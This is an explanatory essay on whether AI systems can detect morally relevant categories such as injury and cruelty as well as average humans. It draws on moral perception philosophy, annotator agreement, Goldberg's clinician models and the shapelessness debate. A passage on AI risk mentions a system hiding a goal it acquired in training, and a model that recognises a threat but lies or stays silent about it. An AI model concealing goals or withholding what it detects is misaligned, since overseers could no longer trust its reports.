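# Can AI systems perceive morally relevant categories as well as humans do?

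## What does it mean to perceive a morally relevant category?

Moral perception is the ability to take in the morally important features of a situation from what one sees, hears or reads. Philosophers have debated it with humans in mind, asking for instance whether a witness literally sees that an act is cruel, or sees a blow and then judges it cruel. It now also matters in practice, because people use AI systems to search text and pictures for threats, abuse and injuries. These are morally relevant categories, meaning kinds of act, state or being whose presence bears on what someone ought to do. People who agree on little else in ethics tend to agree that such things matter, and some conclude that a machine should detect them at least as well as the average person does. Assessing that conclusion requires first deciding what "perceive" means.

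Suppose a man is lying still on a pavement at midday while people walk past him. A passer-by who helps him has done four things. She has registered the physical facts, such as that he is lying on concrete and not moving. She has noticed that one of those facts matters, unlike most of what she can see on the street. She has categorized him, for example as injured rather than asleep. And she has decided what to do.

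A person can manage some of these and fail at others. Audi (2015), in *Moral Perception Defended*, uses the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite see a wounded man and cross to the other side of the road. They may have lacked moral perception, or they may have perceived his need but followed some contrary motive. Their conduct fits both explanations, so conduct alone is poor evidence of what a person, or a machine, has perceived.

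The difference between registering something and noticing it is easier to overlook. In *Attentional Moral Perception*, Vance and Werner (2022) discuss a case from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are sitting on a subway train, and a woman with two fairly full shopping bags is standing near them. John is aware of the woman only in the sense that he could tell you she was there, whereas Joan notices that the woman is uncomfortable. Nothing blocks John's view, and he may know as well as Joan does that discomfort matters morally.

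Comparisons between machines and people are about noticing and categorising. They leave out registering, which belongs to vision and reading in general, and deciding, which involves most of what people disagree about, such as how much a stranger may ask of someone who is late for work. Moral sensitivity is noticing what matters without a prompt. Detection is the narrower task of saying whether a case falls under a category someone has already asked about ("is this man injured?"). A system could answer every such question correctly and still never raise the matter unprompted, so moral sensitivity needs its own experiments.

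Vance and Werner make a similar distinction when they list what a morally perceptive person does well. Such a person notices features that others overlook, recognises when a situation calls for moral attention, and makes fewer mistakes about, for example, whether somebody is suffering. The first two abilities are forms of moral sensitivity, and the third is close to detection.

### Facts, thick concepts and verdicts

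Some morally relevant categories are plain descriptions, such as having a head injury, being fourteen years old, or having consented to an operation. Almost any description can become morally relevant in the right circumstances. In an example from Vance and Werner, the fact that a traffic light is red becomes morally relevant when a car hits a pedestrian while the light is red.

Philosophers call wrong, permissible and ought thin concepts because they evaluate something while describing very little about it. Thick concepts both evaluate and describe. Cruel and humiliating are thick, as are kind, tactful, selfish and boorish, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) gives as examples. The term comes from Bernard Williams, who held, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, that such concepts are both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". On his view,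 the facts control whether the word applies, and applying it normally gives someone a reason to act. Someone who calls a woman courageous, for example, is both reporting that she faces risk willingly and praising her for it.

The kinds depend on one another. Audi argues that a wrong act is always wrong because of something else about it, such as its being a lie, a stabbing, or a broken promise. *What Attentional Moral Perception Cannot Do but Emotions Can* (Hutton, 2023) describes a longer chain, in which an act is unforgivable partly because it is cruel, and cruel because of further facts. Hutton holds that every such chain ends in facts that are not moral. Walking past the man on the pavement is callous because he is hurt, and it may also be wrong.

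Categories further along that chain are not always harder for a machine to perceive. Consent is a descriptive fact, but a photograph will rarely show it, whereas a humiliation can be obvious to everyone in the room. Thick concepts do raise a difficulty of their own, though. John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't grasp the evaluative point of a word like "chaste" could not predict how insiders would apply it to new cases. His argument is closely tied to shapelessness, the thesis that the things a moral term applies to share no pattern that can be stated in non-moral terms.

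### Seeing wrongness, or seeing what makes an act wrong

A dog can see a theft, but nobody supposes that it sees the theft's wrongness. Audi uses this sort of contrast to distinguish perceiving a moral event from perceiving it morally. Philosophers disagree about what a human witness has that the dog lacks.

The ambitious answer, contentful moral perception, is that a suitably skilled person's experience presents cruelty or wrongness itself, alongside colour and shape. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Perception* sets out two standard objections. The first is that perception requires a causal link to the thing perceived, and many doubt that wrongness causes anything. The second is that wrongness does not have a look the way a cat does. Defenders have replies to both. To the first, for instance, they can say that a witness is causally connected to the facts on which the wrongness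 depends, and that this connection is enough.

Vance and Werner prefer a more modest account, attentional moral perception. On this account, people's attention tends to go to "moral difference-makers", the features that make a moral difference in a given situation, such as a wince of pain, and shifts in attention can change moral judgments and decisions. The account doesn't require anyone to see wrongness.

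The psychologists Gantman and Van Bavel flashed words on a screen for 40 to 50 milliseconds, near the limit of conscious sight. Participants identified moral words such as "victim" and "evil" faster and more often than non-moral words of the same length and frequency. However, recognizing the word "evil" is very different from recognizing an evil act, so the result is stronger evidence about how people read words than about how they perceive real situations. Teoh and colleagues provide better evidence that attention affects decisions. They had people accept or reject ways of splitting money with an anonymous partner. In some trials, participants had to look first at either their own payoff or their partner's. The order affected their generosity when they had 1.5 seconds to choose, but not when they had ten.

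Human attention also drifts away from what matters. In another experiment that Vance and Werner describe, participants reported which side of a screen held more dots, and on some trials the experimenters paid them for naming a particular side whether or not it was correct. On those trials, participants looked less at the spots that would have shown them the correct answer. This matters for any comparison with machines because human perception is also flawed.

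Hutton accepts that attentional moral perception exists but denies that it is enough. One reason is that much of what matters cannot be perceived. For example, recognising a racial dog whistle, a remark whose hostile meaning only some listeners catch, requires knowledge of social relations and of how the phrase has come to be used. The other reason is that a person can attend to a non-moral fact without being aware that anything is wrong. Tolstoy believed that capital punishment could serve progress until he watched a beheading in Paris. He already knew what a guillotine does, so paying closer attention to the beheading gave him no new premise. Hutton attributes his change of mind to horror. Emotions respond to memory and background knowledge as well as to the senses, and they also direct attention. Anger, for example, keeps a person's attention on a supposed insult until, perhaps, she notices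 the wry smile of the man who made it and the anger fades.

Hutton's version of this position has changed over time. Hutton argued in *Moral Experience* (2022) that moral experiences are emotions. *Emotion-enriched moral perception* (2024) takes seriously the further possibility that emotions alter perception itself, so that a person moved by an execution might see its wrongness after all.

If perceiving moral categories required emotion, a machine without feelings would be at a disadvantage from the start. McGrath (2025), in *What (if anything) is Moral Experience*, gives a reason to doubt that it does. People usually learn that a shirt is blue by looking at it, but they can also learn it from a text message, because the subject of a belief does not determine how someone must come to hold it. The same is true of beliefs about cruelty. When a witness sees a frustrated parent strike a child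 in a car park, feeling may draw her attention and help her judge that the act was cruel. McGrath thinks that feeling helps with such judgments but is not essential to them, though she grants that someone who is never moved lacks something, including knowledge. Tolstoy's case is also limited as evidence here, because he revised his moral outlook, and people can sort cases under categories they already share without doing that.

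Experimenters can test whether a machine detects a category without settling the separate dispute over whether it has experiences. In a footnote, Vance and Werner distinguish two kinds of salience. Something is phenomenally salient when it stands out in a person's conscious experience. It is functionally salient when her perceptual or cognitive systems give it priority and it is more likely to shape what she thinks and does. Experimenters can check functional salience from a model's outputs. They can ask the model to describe the street and see whether it mentions the man on the pavement, then edit him out of the picture and see whether the model's advice changes. Saying that a machine "perceives" a category can safely mean that its outputs track the category's presence across cases.

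### Agreement and how to score it

Nearly everyone agrees that cruelty matters, but people can still disagree about which acts are cruel. Vance and Werner, discussing McDowell, note that people apply colour words in much the same way but evaluative words far less uniformly. Audi describes a domineering man who shakes a smaller man's hand hard enough to redden it. One onlooker might see intimidation and another enthusiasm, even if both think intimidation is bad. A researcher who has established only that people care about intimidation therefore does not yet know which answer about the handshake to mark as correct.

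In practice, researchers score people and models against a reference label, which they treat as correct. They derive it from the labels of annotators, people who label cases for a study or for training a model. A common method is a majority vote, which treats a three-to-two split the same as unanimous agreement. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) instead models the disagreement statistically, on the view that some of it is real and not merely noise.

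Once there is a reference label, a labeller can be wrong either by missing a case that belongs to the category (a false negative) or by flagging one that does not (a false positive). The invented numbers below describe three people who each look through 1,000 street photographs, of which 100 show a person in distress.

| Labeller | Found (of 100) | False negatives | False positives (of 900) | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
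|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant | 60 | 40 | 18 | 94.2% | 79% |
| Jumpy | 90 | 10 | 90 | 90% | 90% |
| Never flags anything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90% | 50% |

Plain accuracy is the share of all answers that are right. Because distress is rare in these photographs, a labeller who never flags anything scores as well as the jumpy one, and the reluctant one beats both despite missing 40 people in distress. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of members found and the share of non-members correctly left out. For the reluctant labeller, it is (60/100 + 882/900) / 2, or 79%. A labeller who flags nothing, or everything, gets 50%.

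Balanced accuracy gives the two error rates equal weight, which is also a choice. Half of the jumpy labeller's 180 flags are false alarms. On a pavement, a false alarm means waking someone from a nap, and most people would gladly accept that to reach the injured man. They might not accept as many false alarms if the flags were accusations of child abuse.

### Moral foundations theory

Many studies of moral content in text take their categories from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral intuition that Jonathan Haidt developed with several colleagues. Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, measured five sets of intuitions:

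- care: sensitivity to suffering, and the wish to protect others from harm
- fairness: reciprocity, justice and the punishment of cheats
- loyalty: standing by one's own group
- authority: respect for legitimate rank and tradition
- sanctity, or purity: ideals of cleanliness, self-control and spiritual purity, with disgust behind them

In an early application of the theory to American politics, Graham, Haidt and Nosek found in four studies that liberals relied on care and fairness more than on the other three foundations, while conservatives relied on all five more evenly. The theory describes what people moralise but leaves open whether they are right to do so.

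Researchers dispute whether there are exactly five moral foundations and whether they are the same everywhere. Iurino and Saucier tested the short form of the theory's questionnaire across 27 countries and found it hard to fit a five-part model to the answers. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* reports the opposite from 30 Western and non-Western societies, also using the short form. Some of the theory's founders have since split fairness into equality and proportionality. The poor fit in the first study is a reason not to treat the five labels as a description of morality itself. It doesn't refute the theory, because a questionnaire can work poorly across cultures even if the theory behind it is sound.

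Researchers still use the categories of Moral Foundations Theory, largely for convenience. *Modeling Political Discourse with Sentence-BERT and BERTopic* (2025) attributes the theory's wide adoption partly to its ready-made dictionary of moral terms. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset built on the same labels, adds that the foundations map naturally onto language and have proved useful across many kinds of text, though it also cites doubts about relying on the dictionary alone. A dictionary can miss moral content that is expressed without moral vocabulary. "It was heartless to leave him suffering there" contains words associated with care, while "A man lay on the pavement for an hour and nobody stopped" describes the same event without any.

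## Why would human agreement imply that machines do no worse than the average person?

The argument from agreement has four steps:

1. People largely agree about which cases fall under a morally relevant category, such as injury or cruelty.
2. Their agreement rests on something in the cases that they can pick up.
3. A learner that gets the same evidence, and enough labelled cases, can pick it up too.
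4. So the learner will do no worse than the average person at deciding which cases fall under the category.

The average-human standard is the typical accuracy of one person, which is usually lower than the accuracy of a majority vote or an expert. The argument concerns only detection, not moral sensitivity.

Researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make the behaviour of machines ethically acceptable, relied on human agreement before today's language models existed. In *GenEth* (2018), Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson expected consensus in many of the areas where autonomous machines would work, because people agree more readily about how machines should treat them than about how they should treat one another. Their program inferred general principles from cases on which ethicists agreed. When the Andersons gave 28 multiple-choice questions to five ethicists, 123 of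 the 140 answers (88%) matched the program's. This is weaker support than it sounds, because about 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from, and one of the five ethicists had worked on the project. The method also relied on ethicists to identify the relevant features of each case, so the program did not have to find them in a text or a picture.

### What the argument assumes

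The agreement has to be about particular cases, such as whether the crushing handshake was intimidation, and it has to exceed what chance would produce. When a category is rare, a high rate of raw agreement can be weak evidence, because chance alone can produce it. Suppose two people each flag a random tenth of a pile of photographs as showing distress, without looking at them. They will both flag 1% of the pile and both leave 81% unflagged, so they will agree on 82% of the photographs.

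If two people label photographs separately and agree far more often than they would by chance, something in the photographs is probably guiding them both. But they might be responding to something other than the category they were asked about, such as torn clothes, and so both mark a healthy man in torn clothes as injured. People can also agree because they have read the same commentary, for instance about whether a politician's remark was a slur, in which case their agreement comes partly from the commentary. The argument also assumes that whatever people respond to has a pattern a learner could find, which defenders of shapelessness deny.

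The argument applies only when the machine and the person have the same evidence. A passer-by who is unsure about a man lying on the pavement can walk round him, listen to his breathing and ask whether he is all right. A model with one photograph of the scene can do none of this, so the argument doesn't fail if the model does worse. Psychologists who compare human experts with statistical formulas have a similar rule. According to CogSci Summaries, a collection of notes on research papers, a fair comparison requires both sides to decide from the same data, although they may have learned how to decide from different data. For example, a clinician may have learned from patients, while the formula was derived from hospital records.

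That allowance matters for moral categories because people and machines learn about them differently. Someone judging whether a remark was humiliating has probably been humiliated herself. A language model has read an enormous number of descriptions of humiliation, mostly by people who know what it is like. Giving both the same transcript makes the test fair, but we have to run the test to find out whether reading is an adequate substitute for experience.

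Being able to learn a category also doesn't imply recognising it at least as well as people do. A student can learn to recognise birdsong from a teacher and remain worse at it than the teacher. A learner whose labels come from people would probably copy their mistakes and add some of its own. The argument is incomplete without a reason why the learner might gain more accuracy than it loses.

### How a copy can beat the people it copies

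Many human mistakes are random. People get tired, skim, or press the wrong key, and these slips tend to cancel out when several people judge the same case.

Suppose five people judge independently whether each photograph shows someone in distress, and each is right 75% of the time. Their majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

- exactly three right: 10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² = 26.4%
- exactly four right: 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 = 39.6%
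- all five right: 0.75⁵ = 23.7%

Together these come to about 90%. Suppose a model learns from the majority's answers and reproduces them in 90% of new cases, and is equally likely to depart from the majority whether the majority is right or wrong. The model is right when it copies a correct majority or departs from a mistaken one, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 0.896 + 0.1 × 0.104, or about 82%, which is seven percentage points higher than each person's. To do only as well as one judge, it would need to match the majority in about 82% of cases. Even if the model departed from the majority only when the majority was right, it would be right about 80% of the time.

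All of this depends on the judges making different mistakes. Suppose instead that all five share a blind spot, such as always missing distress in people who are smiling. In all other cases they err independently, just often enough to keep each judge's overall accuracy at 75%.

| Share of cases in the blind spot | One judge | Majority of five | Model that copies 90% of majority answers | Copying rate needed to equal one judge |
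|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| 10% | 75% | 87% | 79% | 84% |
| 20% | 75% | 80% | 74% | 92% |
| 25% | 75% | 75% | 70% | 100% |

When the blind spot covers a quarter of the cases, it accounts for every mistake the judges make. A majority vote then corrects none of those mistakes, and a model that copies the judges imperfectly does worse than they do.

This creates a tension in the argument, because averaging helps most where people disagree. Two independent judges who are each right 75% of the time give the same answer in only 62.5% of cases, which hardly counts as agreement. If two people agree in 95% of cases and their mistakes are independent, each must be right about 97% of the time. A model would then have to match the majority in about 97% of cases to be as accurate as either of them. If their mistakes are not independent, they may be less accurate than that,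 but the model will tend to learn the mistakes they share. Strong agreement therefore makes a category easier to learn from examples, since the labels are consistent, but it also raises the accuracy a model needs to match the average person.

Shared mistakes are also hard to discover. If researchers use the majority vote as the reference label, they will count a case that everyone gets wrong as one that everyone gets right. In the bottom row of the table, each judge would score 100% and the model 90%, though their true accuracies are 75% and 70%. To find the shared mistakes, researchers would need another source of truth, such as asking the smiling people how they felt.

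### Goldberg's clinicians

Even a model trained to imitate just one person has made more accurate judgments than that person. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, reanalysed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated how likely each of 861 psychiatric patients was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a linear model, which is a weighted sum of the scores, choosing the weights that best predicted that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build the models.

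Goldberg then measured how closely the psychologists' judgments and their models' predictions correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.28 for the typical psychologist and 0.31 for the typical model, and 86% of the models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built each model from only a tenth of the profiles and tested it on the rest, the model was still more accurate than the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

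The explanation is that a psychologist "has his days", as Goldberg put it, and may judge the same profile differently on a Monday and a Friday. The model applies the psychologist's usual policy every time. It also loses something, because a weighted sum cannot express every insight a person might have, such as that two scores matter only in combination. Goldberg wrote the balance as an equation:

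gain = G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) − C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₛ measures how well the linear model predicts the psychologist's ratings, and Rₑ measures how well the best possible linear model predicts the diagnoses. G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. C measures how well the part of the ratings that the psychologist's model misses tracks the diagnoses. Roughly, the first half of the equation is what the model gains by being consistent, and the second half is what it loses by being simple. For the typical psychologist in the study, the gain was about 0.07 and the loss about 0.05.

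Goldberg also averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings into a single pooled judge, which scored 0.35. A model of the pooled judge did no better, scoring 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency. The results fall in the same order as in the invented example with five judges, with the pool first, the model of the pool second, and the typical individual last.

Goldberg also warned about blind spots, quoting Cronbach and Gleser, who had written in 1965 that if judges share misconceptions about the value of a piece of information, a simulation of those judges will weight it badly too. In Goldberg's data, a linear model fitted directly to the diagnoses reached 0.46, while the typical model of a psychologist reached 0.31. The best model of a psychologist reached 0.43, but Goldberg saw no reliable way to tell which psychologist to copy without the diagnoses. For cruelty,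 there is usually no equivalent record to check against, only more human judgments.

Later studies mostly supported Goldberg. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reviewed several of them. In one, students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, and every student's model predicted better than the student did. The only published exception Dawes knew of was a study in which bank loan officers judged which firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right about 74% of the firms and their models about 72%. But when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios used in the models, 72% of the models beat their officers.

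Dawes and Bernard Corrigan also built thousands of models with random weights, constrained only so that each factor counted in a sensible direction. A higher test score, for instance, always counted in a student's favour. On average these models did about as well as the models of the judges, and weighting everything equally did better still. The models of the judges therefore succeeded more because they combined sensible information consistently than because they had captured anyone's expertise.

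Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to look at and describing it, but bad at combining those observations into an overall judgment. He illustrated this with a study of doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model predicted survival using features the same doctors had recorded.

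This limits what we can conclude about moral categories from Goldberg's result. His models started with 11 numbers that someone else had chosen and measured, whereas a system that has to detect an injured man in a street photograph starts with pixels. Most of its task is picking out the relevant features, which Dawes thought people did well. Modern neural networks learn their own features, so they may do this well too, but we can't tell from a result about weighted sums of test scores.

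### Shared values, faces and GPT-4

Similar arguments have appeared in the debate about whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Much of that debate concerns the goals such a system would have, and one disputed question is whether a machine could learn human values accurately.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued from agreement in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. In a passage quoted in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, they reasoned that values cannot be very complex, because almost everyone in a society understands them and children learn them within a few years. Science can become enormously complex because people divide the work, whereas each child has to learn nearly all of a society's values.

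This is a good reason to think that a child can learn to recognise cruelty from a manageable number of examples, but a weaker reason to think that a machine can. *Some quick thoughts* points out that children are born disposed to want certain things, including cooperation. That point is about motives, but a similar worry applies to recognition. A child who has been hurt may need only a few examples to grasp what "hurt" means, while something that has never been hurt may need many more. A language model does have many more, so the worry is more about how much data a machine needs than about whether it can learn.

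In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) compared values with faces in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk. Yudkowsky had argued that human value is "fragile" because, if a single component such as our dislike of boredom were left out, the ideal future might turn out to be one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replied that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, yet systems trained on photographs of faces almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and an adult trying to write down everything people value might forget boredom, but a system that learns from examples is unlikely to make either mistake.

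Grace made a point close to the third step of the argument from agreement. If people also learn their values largely from examples, then the differences between people's values come from a process similar to the one that produces a machine's errors, and those errors might be about as large as the differences. More data should make the errors smaller. She made an exception for a system that acquired some other goal in training and hid it, because its values could be almost anything.

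Ronny Fernandez objected that people recognise faces perfectly, but not good outcomes. Anyone can see when a generated face looks wrong, so the people building the generator get reliable feedback. But a plan or a state of the world can look wonderful and be awful, and if people label it as good, a system that learns from them will label it as good too. This is a blind spot in the labels, like those in the table above.

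How much force the objection has depends on the category. For visible injuries, people are close to the position they are in with faces, though not quite in it. For deception they are much further away, since a successful lie is by definition one that its audience did not recognise. Grace's comparison therefore supports the argument best for categories whose instances are plain to see. (Other critics objected that the most face-like image according to a face classifier may not look like a face at all, but that concerns searches for extreme cases.)

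In 2023, Matthew Barnett claimed that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year, could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average human, at least when someone described them in text. He pointed out that it usually gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what its users meant, not just what they literally said.

Barnett was responding to an old worry about telling a machine what we want. In an essay by Yudkowsky, someone wishes for his mother to be further from the centre of a burning building but doesn't specify that she should come out alive and unhurt. Barnett observed that any ordinary person would make the judgments missing from this wish. He argued that if the problem was to get those judgments into a machine, then an ordinary person's judgment was the right standard, and it would be unreasonable to demand a better judge of morality.

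His evidence was everyday experience with GPT-4. He did not test the model and a sample of people on the same cases, so his claim is best read as a prediction of what such a test would find. One critic replied that you could also get a judge of this quality by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. The critic meant that access to such a judge does little to make a powerful AI safe, but the comparison also shows how modest the average-human standard is.

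### Recognising values and caring about them

The most common reply to arguments of this kind is that understanding human values is different from caring about them. Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky is associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this reply to Pope and Belrose in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023). He wrote that it was obvious and "never under dispute" that an AI would be able to figure out what humans want, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Yudkowsky made the same distinction, between what a system can predict and what it prefers, in reply to Barnett. He said he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of.

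A person can be good at perceiving morally relevant categories and still act badly. A con artist, for example, may be unusually quick to notice that a woman is lonely and trusting, and then use this to rob her.

Barnett replied that he had claimed only that GPT-4 could identify human values, in answers that anyone could read, and not that it cared about them. Pope gave Soares a different reply, saying that he and Belrose had been arguing that human values are easy for a system to internalise and use in its decisions, so an AI would become aligned with people before it became capable of destroying civilisation. That is a claim about caring, and it needs much more support than Barnett's.

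The reply therefore doesn't undermine the argument from agreement, which concludes only that a machine can tell which cases are cruel. Soares and Yudkowsky accept something close to that conclusion, even though they are pessimistic about AI in general. But they were mainly discussing what very capable systems could work out, and their view does not establish that any particular model now recognises cruelty as reliably as an average person.

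Caring matters to detection in one respect. Researchers can score only the answers a model gives, and a model that recognised a threat might have a reason not to report it. Barnett allowed for this when he distinguished private understanding from a judgment that people can inspect, since a system with only private understanding might lie or stay silent. A false negative from such a system would look the same as a failure to perceive.

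## Do moral categories have a pattern that a machine can learn?

According to the shapelessness thesis, cruel acts share no pattern that anyone could state in non-moral terms. If that is true, a machine might memorise the acts people have already called cruel and still fail to recognise a new one. This possibility threatens the argument from agreement.

The thesis goes back to John McDowell's 1981 essay *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following*, which attacks the view that a value judgment has two separable parts, detecting a neutral fact and having an attitude towards it. On that view, an outsider who didn't share the attitude could still learn to detect the fact, and so apply "cruel" to the same acts as everyone else. McDowell found this implausible. According to *Shapelessness and the Thick* (Roberts 2011), his explanation is that there may be no neutral fact for the outsider to detect.

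McDowell accepted that moral differences depend on non-moral ones, a relation philosophers call supervenience. If one act is cruel and another is not, they must also differ in some other way, such as who got hurt or why. But this doesn't guarantee that cruel acts resemble one another in any non-moral way. Every winning raffle ticket differs from every losing one in its number, but the winning numbers may have nothing else in common, so someone who has seen fifty of them can't predict the next.

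### Trying to define cruelty

Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes examples from the philosopher Margaret Little. Kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting somebody's invitation to a party might be cruel. A spinal tap, in which a doctor pushes a needle into a patient's lower back, also hurts, but it isn't cruel.

Suppose an outsider tries to work out the rule. "Causes pain" covers Little's three cruel acts, but also the spinal tap. Adding "without benefiting the person hurt" excludes the spinal tap but still includes a man who steps on someone's foot on a crowded bus. Adding "on purpose" excludes him, but also the forgotten invitation. The outsider could then make an exception for people one ought to have remembered, but "ought" is a moral term, and "benefit" arguably is too.

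One extra detail can also move an act from one category to another. In an example from Simon Kirchin, refusing chocolate to a young child who desperately wants it might be cruel, but kind if the point is to protect her teeth. If someone has just hurt her feelings, sharing the chocolate might be kinder. Roberts notes that interrupting a friend is usually impolite, but can be tactful if it stops him from making a blunder.

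These examples show that simple rules fail, but not that every rule would. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that moral concepts are shapeless for all we know. He points out that we could equally say they are not shapeless for all we know.

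Shapelessness is often held alongside moral particularism, a family of views, most associated with Jonathan Dancy, that give general principles little or no role in morality. Tsu (2012) explains in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* that if all wrong acts shared some natural feature, such as reducing happiness, we could turn that feature into a principle. A particularist who thinks morality cannot be reduced to principles must therefore deny that wrong acts share such a feature. Keeping a promise, for instance, may not be right at all if the promise was to do something immoral.

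Much of the dispute over particularism is about whether an act was wrong, which most detection tasks leave out. Whether breaking a promise was wrong may depend on the circumstances, but a promise was broken either way. Particularism matters more for thick concepts such as cruelty, because the circumstances help determine whether an act is cruel.

### The pattern argument

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith replied to the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with a case in which our moral judgment changes as we learn more non-moral facts. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. Then we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and we change our minds. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first judgment.

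Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, as Tsu reports it, starts from the fact that people learn a word such as "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it correctly to acts they have never come across. People can't have memorised every case, so the three philosophers conclude that the cases must share a pattern that people have picked up, even if it is enormously complex and nobody can put it into words.

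The pattern need not be a single shared feature. Wittgenstein argued that games have nothing common to all of them, only overlapping similarities. One game may share feature F1 with a second, which shares F2 with a third, which shares F3 with a fourth. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that all four games still have something in common, namely that each has F1 or F2 or F3. They add that if the non-moral features of right acts had no pattern, it would be incredible that people apply "right" to those acts so consistently.

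Tsu denies that any of this proves there is a pattern. Following Jay Garfield, he objects that if the pattern is too complex to state, someone needs to explain how people with limited minds learn it. Other objections draw on rival accounts of concepts. Eleanor Rosch's experiments found that people recognise robins as birds faster than they recognise penguins as birds, which suggests that they rely on features of typical birds rather than one that all birds share. John Horty thinks that having a concept involves knowing defaults, such as that birds fly, and knowing when to set them aside. Tsu also points out that we use the word "jade" consistently for jadeite and nephrite, two minerals with different structures and chemical compositions.

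These are reasonable objections to the claim that all cruel acts share one feature, but they give little reason to doubt that a machine could learn what cruelty is. Typical features, defaults with exceptions, and separate clusters are all regularities that a program can learn. Given enough labelled stones, it could learn to recognise jade as two clusters without information about mineralogy. Garfield's objection is also weaker against machines, because a program can train on far more examples than a child will ever meet.

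Tsu takes another reply from McDowell, and it is harder to answer. The acts may have no pattern of their own and be united instead by how people respond to them. Tsu describes a Chinese man, no longer young, who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner might watch several such dances, notice everything they have in common, and still not know why they count as piety or, presumably, what else would. He lacks what Wittgenstein called a form of life, a shared background of interests, feelings and habits.

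Väyrynen accepts for the sake of argument that we cannot reliably extend "cruel" to new cases just from the non-moral features of old ones, but he denies that this has anything to do with morality. The same seems to be true of "painful", which isn't an evaluative term. It may even be true of "horse" and "red", since philosophers have struggled to define either in independent terms. The examples show only that we can't say what cruel acts have in common without using "cruel" or a similar word.

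Väyrynen is interested in what shapelessness implies for theories of ethics, but his argument matters for machines too. Image classifiers learned to recognise horses without anyone first defining a horse. So the lack of a non-moral definition of cruelty is not in itself a reason to think machines can't learn to recognise it. Cruelty might still be much harder to learn to recognise than horses.

### What would stop a machine

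People who say that moral categories are shapeless could mean any of the following:

- There is no pattern.
- There is a pattern, but nobody can state it as a rule.
- There is a pattern, but only someone with human concerns can follow it.

If moral categories had no pattern of any kind, training a machine on them would be useless. It could memorise labelled cases, but it would have to guess about new ones. People would have to guess too, but they don't, since they often agree about new cases without consulting each other. McDowell didn't think they were guessing either. On Roberts's reading, he held that cruel acts do have something in common, but that it is evaluative.

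If nobody can state a pattern, it is hard for programmers to write rules for it by hand, but they can still train a machine on examples, which is what people do when they can't write down the rule. Väyrynen would not count this as shapelessness, because a pattern too complicated for human language or thought is still a pattern.

The claim about human concerns is the one that could prevent a machine from learning moral categories, but it is ambiguous. Following a concern might mean sharing it, or it might only mean being able to predict the judgments it leads to. An atheist who marries into a devout family can learn which jokes her in-laws will find blasphemous without being offended herself. But she has many other human concerns to draw on, and a machine may have none. If it has none, whether it can still learn moral categories depends on how much it can learn about human concerns without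 sharing them.

Roberts distinguishes the view that McDowell's outsider cannot possibly predict how insiders will use the word from the view that he is merely very unlikely to, because the relevant features are too hard to pick out for someone who doesn't make the insiders' evaluations. The first view is hard to defend if human judgments depend on the brain. A witness's brain combines light and sound with what it has retained from the past, and produces the judgment that an act was cruel. A machine that accurately modelled this process, from non-moral inputs to moral judgment, would give the same answers. The process may be too complicated to learn from any realistic amount of data, but that is the second view, which experiments can test.

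Language models are also not quite the outsiders McDowell had in mind, because they learn from insiders' own use of the word "cruel." Their training text is full of people calling acts cruel, denying that they were, and explaining why. McDowell allowed that someone might invent a neutral word for the things insiders call cruel, but suspected that people could learn it only by first mastering "cruel" itself. Even if he is right about someone who has only neutral descriptions, a model trained on this text might still learn the category.

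### Why examples are not enough

Any finite set of examples can be continued in more than one way. Someone who has seen 2, 4, 6, 8 will probably continue with 10, but infinitely many other rules also produce those first four numbers. Philosophers make the same point with the invented word "grue", which in Tsu's version applies to things that look green up to today and to things that look blue after today. Everything correctly called green so far was also grue.

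The number of ways to extend a set of labels to new cases grows very quickly. Suppose a case has ten features, each either present or absent, such as whether an act caused pain or whether the other person consented. There are then 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible cases. Even if someone labelled 1,000 of them, each of the remaining 24 could still be inside or outside the category, so 2²⁴ classifications, or more than 16 million, would fit every label. A learner can choose among them only if it already favours some over others.

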